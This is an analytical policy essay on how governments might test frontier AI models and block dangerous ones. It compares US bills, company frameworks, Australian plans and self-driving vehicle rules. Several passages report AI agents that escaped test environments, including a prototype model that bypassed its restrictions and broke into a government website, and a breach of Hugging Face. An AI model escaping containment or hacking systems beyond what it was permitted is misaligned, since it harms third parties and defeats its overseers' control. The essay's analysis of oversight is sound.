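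Neither law sets a test result that a system must reach before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the two laws with other American and international rules and finds wide agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess their models and reduce the risks. There is much less agreement on outside testing. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to their bill in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators dropped it from theirs after fierce opposition. Illinois has since approved a bill that includes it.

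These laws can still affect a release. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, for instance for making a false statement about catastrophic risk or ignoring its own framework. The threat of a fine encourages companies to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer of them. A developer could lawfully release a dangerous model if its framework allowed the risk and it described the model honestly.

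Publication, unlike private filing, lets outsiders criticise a developer's reasoning. METR and others could criticise Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written much of it down. But both states let developers remove sensitive material from what they publish, and the missing parts may be the most informative, as they were in METR's November review.

### Federal tests without a pass mark

The federal government tests models by agreement with their developers. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes reviews that include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and notes that CAISI's earlier work with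 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses that the companies then fixed.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It did not say whether any had stopped a release, according to a BBC story published by MyJoyOnline. The tests may well have made some models safer. But CAISI announced no pass mark or consequence for a bad result, so a company that takes part promises only access to its model.

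The White House briefly considered a stronger rule. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, later said the administration was studying an order that would allow such models to be released to the public only after they had been "proven safe". According to CSIS, the order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme in which participating companies give the government access to models before release.

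Later that month the government did restrict two models, using a law written for another purpose. CSIS reports that an export-control directive issued on 12 June blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for anyone who was not an American citizen. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, gave a similar account, reported by the Hungarian news site Mandiner. He said the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law to keep the models from the public for a time because of their hacking abilities.

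CSIS and Lieu both say the government used export law, but CSIS describes an order that limited who could use the models, while Lieu describes a delayed release. Both could be true, since a company that can't check every customer's citizenship may have to withhold a model from all of them. Neither mentions a test that the models failed or a score that would have lifted the restriction.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety test because they are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. But export controls do show that the American government can act within weeks when it is worried enough, even without a law designed for the purpose.

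### Self-driving vehicles need several kinds of proof

Regulators of self-driving vehicles combine methods that the other AI rules mostly use separately. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 and applied by many countries in Europe and Asia, covers systems that steer a car within its lane on motorways. It includes a measured test with a pass mark.

In one part of the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term reflects braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the system's reaction. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds. At that speed, a system fails if it hits a vehicle that cut in with 1.5 seconds left before impact, but under the rule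 a collision may be unavoidable if only one second was left.

The testers choose the speeds and distances, so the manufacturer can't prepare for one known schedule as Volkswagen did. They also test the car on public roads. Auditors examine the manufacturer's analysis of what could go wrong and its procedures for managing safety. After the sale, the manufacturer must watch for dangerous incidents and report them. UN guidelines agreed in 2024 extend this combination of tests, audits and monitoring to automated driving in general and add a safety case.

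Track tests, safety cases and reports from the road each make up for a weakness in another. A track test measures real braking but covers only a few situations. The safety case can cover many more, though it may rest on an inaccurate simulation. Reports from the road can reveal that error, but only after the car has put people at risk.

European Union rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an overall risk figure of one death per ten million hours of driving, though a manufacturer may justify a different measure. Showing this directly would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, by the rule of three. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night would need about 34 years, so the manufacturer has to rely on simulation and argument for most of the claim.

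In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard excludes drunk and reckless drivers, so it is stricter than the average death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, but it is also harder to measure because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers. The law commissions whose proposals led to the Act recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case, which the regulator would check with its own tests.

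While a vehicle is authorised under the British scheme, a company will be responsible for how it drives. The regulator will be able to demand data from that company, and to suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles prove less safe on the road than the evidence suggested. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

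## Should a government be able to block a model that fails?

An American company can release an AI model that does badly in a government test unless officials use some other law to stop it, as they did with export controls in June 2026. Legislators and AI companies proposed several plans that year to change this. The table compares the main plans as they stood in early December.

| Proposal | Who tests | What counts as failing | Who can block | Status |
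|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI, before release | Not defined | Nobody | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | The developer, then an independent evaluator | A missing or poor review, or a finding of significant risk | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Basis of a draft bill |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Independent auditors | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | In the House, with a rewrite under way |
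| Senate draft (September) | Not agreed | Not published | The government, subject to challenge in court | Stalled, with no public text |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Under revision |
| Australia's planned law (November) | The country's AI Safety Institute | Not defined | Not announced | No draft text |
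| Dario Amodei's principles (November) | Government agencies or licensed testers | Abilities above a limit without matching safeguards | The government | Outline only |

None of them includes a published test score that a model would have to reach. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, instead have a bill that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

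### A regulator like the one for aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects, would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

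An aircraft manufacturer has a definite test to pass, since it must show that everyone can leave the cabin within 90 seconds. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay, and it contains no equivalent. Developers would test their own models, publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of it. One option in the framework would let an agency impose fines, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It could do so if it found one of four violations:

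- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and reviews.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

Three of these concern the quality of the review, and the fourth depends on somebody's judgement of a written argument, so the framework is much closer to safety-case regulation than to an evacuation trial. The burden of proof also differs, because an airliner can't carry passengers until its manufacturer has shown it is safe, whereas a model could go on sale under Anthropic's framework unless somebody found it dangerous. The outside review would follow each six-monthly risk report, not each release.

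In its October review of Anthropic's own risk report, METR judged that the risk was low but the evidence was inadequate. An aviation regulator would normally withhold approval in that situation. Under the framework, though, METR's verdict would not clearly amount to any of the four violations, since METR did not find a significant risk. The agency could act only if it ruled that such a weak report did not count as the report the law required.

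By contrast, Amodei's essay asks the FDA and its European counterpart to work out now what it would take for them to accept AI simulation in place of some slow experiments, such as animal tests of toxicity or part of the control group in a trial. The two requests are compatible, because researchers can check a simulated trial against many real ones before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check a risk report against. But Anthropic sells the kind of AI that would do the simulating, so regulators would be wise to get advice on that standard elsewhere.

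### From company plans to bills

OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Amodei's essay, would require a government evaluation by CAISI before release. But as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the tests were unfinished by a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If the deadline were 30 days and CAISI needed 45, customers could have the model 15 days before anyone had the results.

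Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body funded by the industry. Such a body would depend on developers as a group for its income, but not on any one of them.

Congress has shown more interest in a power to block models. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and other members introduced in the House on 23 July, sets requirements that vary with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

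In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Such a demand would amount to asking for a safety case. The senators had not agreed on who should run the tests, and by the end of September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

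Politico then obtained a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises its terms. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the federal government could suspend it. After safety campaigners attacked the bill, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the section overriding state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

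The bill's definition of danger sets a threshold for the amount of harm but not for its likelihood. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to 100 deaths on average, but a judge might not call it imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has done $1 billion of damage or caused widespread deaths, so the government would have no earlier disaster to cite. It would have to persuade the judge of every step between a test score and 50 deaths, and most of those steps are modelled.

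The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk next year. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law and that President Trump still preferred the industry to police itself.

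Australia's government is further along politically, but it has published less detail. On 10 November it announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and maintain security throughout development. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no start date and no threshold for deciding which models are covered. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", but the government has not said whether the regulator could stop a release.

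### Models that are dangerous before anyone buys them

METR argued in 2025 that a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company that built it, in which case testing it before public release is too late. Two incidents in 2026 supported this argument. In one, in June, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the information the model reached was not sensitive personal data.

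The break-in at Hugging Face also involved an unreleased OpenAI model. It began during one of OpenAI's own tests, which prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. No condition of sale would have prevented either incident. The Hugging Face case shows that testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. A government that requires more such tests will need rules about where developers run them and how they keep the model from reaching the internet.

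Legislators can easily leave gaps in a power to block AI systems. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

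European law may have the same gap. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could recall a model that misbehaves after it goes on sale but could do little if the model misbehaved during testing before then.

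Among the newer American proposals, the FRONTIER Act's emergency order and Anthropic's draft bill both also cover a company's internal use of its models. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation that would go further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.

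A waiting period would let testers examine a finished model before the company used it internally. It would not help during training, when the model is still changing and a pass might be out of date within days. A regulator could then require developers to report every escape and could test the containment itself, for instance by hiring specialists to try to break out of the training environment.

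A test at release would still be worth having. Unless somebody steals a model, criminals and careless customers can't misuse it until they have access to it. The two break-ins are a reason to test earlier as well.

### Too few evaluators, and the wrong incentives

Anthropic's framework acknowledges that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators. OpenAI's blueprint would also need private assessors, who would first have to be trained and certified. Khan suggests the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently, because there are only about five frontier developers. Australia has chosen this route. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that its AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, but also quotes the head of the Australian Computer Society asking where the qualified people would come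 from.

A developer that can choose its evaluator also has a reason to choose a lenient one. Suppose three evaluators would give a certain dangerous model a clean review 10%, 20% and 60% of the time. If the government assigned one at random, the model would get a clean review 30% of the time. If the developer chose the most lenient, it would get one 60% of the time, and the two stricter evaluators would lose business until they relaxed their standards. The laboratory that tested Celotex's cladding had similarly grown too close to its paying customers.

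Anthropic's framework proposes sensible remedies, including licences, a common industry fund to pay evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment. Its weaker draft bill let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and let evaluators certify themselves. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Cimino replied that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent companies from shopping for evaluators.

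Amodei's November principles include evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. They would see much more than an outsider who gets a model for three days, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra. But they would work alongside the people they were judging, so the government might need to rotate them.

### Standards that go out of date

Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, argued in October that detailed rules become outdated with each generation of models and that voluntary codes are too weak when companies are competing. He proposed that the government set a standard for a company's safety process and leave the company to find, test and manage its own risks. The Russian report *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026) lists workplace safety and banking supervision among his precedents.

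Banking is an awkward precedent, because the banks' approved models understated their risks and regulators had to add a numerical floor.

Charlton is right that test questions age quickly, but the tolerable failure rate need not change with them. If a regulator decides that an AI agent may make an unauthorised payment in at most one task in 10,000, that limit makes as much sense for next year's model as for this year's, even though testers will need new tasks. England has changed its airtightness limit only once since 2002. A limit on a dangerous ability is harder to keep fixed, because its meaning depends on existing safeguards and on what people can already do without the model.

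Someone must have the power to update the test. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft bill because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, yet would override states that might do so. Congress would have to pass a new law for every improvement. Khan, by contrast, warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, usually the companies. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods jointly with the developers it tests. American administrative law offers some protection, because an agency that changes a binding rule must normally publish its plan, invite comments and give reasons.

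### The cost to smaller companies

Testing rules can protect established companies from new competitors, because a large developer can spread the cost over more customers. Khan compares compulsory audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier developers. David Sacks, who formerly oversaw AI policy at the White House, said that Anthropic's bill set the threshold for frontier models so low that it could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

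Anthropic's June framework would exempt most start-ups. It would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $100 million of revenue and $300 million of research spending would be exempt, however dangerous its model. That is tolerable while dangerous models are very expensive to train. Anthropic expects the computing needed to train them to fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on models' abilities may then make more sense.

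A fixed test may be easier on newcomers than a safety case, provided that the test doesn't require them to hire a team of specialists to elicit the model's full capabilities. A small company would struggle to produce anything like Anthropic's 186-page risk report, but it could much more easily submit a model to a standard test that a public agency runs free of charge.

### A power that a president could abuse

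The American government has already used export restrictions to stop Anthropic from selling two of its models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the restrictions took effect on 12 June and ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Whatever the reasons for either decision, a company in that position has grounds to fear a law that would let officials shut down its products at will.

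Bullock thinks the fear of political abuse could justify a weaker shutdown power. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act but acknowledged that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse emergency powers. Under the protections listed in Anthropic's framework, the agency might have to go to court, would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and could act only on the listed violations, not on its own estimate of the risk.

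Too much protection would make the power useless. Hashim says that under the draft bill, the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A model that can copy itself or attack a power grid could do its damage before the court reached a decision.

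For that reason, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. The post's best point is that the government can already do this, and did in June, but it had to improvise, which damaged foreign customers' trust in American technology. A formal power with a quick appeal would be better for the companies as well. Anthropic's own framework includes such an option for emergencies, with orders that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

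A published pass mark would be a further protection. Suppose every AI agent has to keep unauthorised payments below one in 10,000 tasks. A government could not then fail a model with a rate of one in 20,000 because it disliked the developer, or quietly pass a favoured developer's model at one in 1,000. Officials could still write a test with a particular company's weakness in mind, which is easy when there are only about five companies, but they would have to do so in public and apply the same test to everyone. A judge could also check a failure rate much faster than a 186-page argument.

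### Whether voluntary review is enough

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. Defenders of this approach can point out that, without any law requiring it, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

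Voluntary restraint weakens when it puts a company at a disadvantage. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop later ones, although Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90. The difference is understandable, because a company that waits three months alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would make them all wait. Amodei argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

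A compulsory evaluation without a power to block, like the one proposed in OpenAI's blueprint, could still influence a release if the results were public, because customers might refuse to buy a model that had done badly. The blueprint also relies on companies being liable for severe harms. If a developer released a model despite a bad result and people died, the victims' families could use the result in court.

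Khan notes that the blueprint states this liability as a single principle and leaves the details to Congress. Even a well-drafted rule would deter some failures better than others. A developer that expects to pay for a $10 million data leak has good reason to prevent it. If its model helped cause $5 trillion of damage, the developer would go bankrupt after paying a fraction of that. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the disasters that a power to block is meant to prevent.
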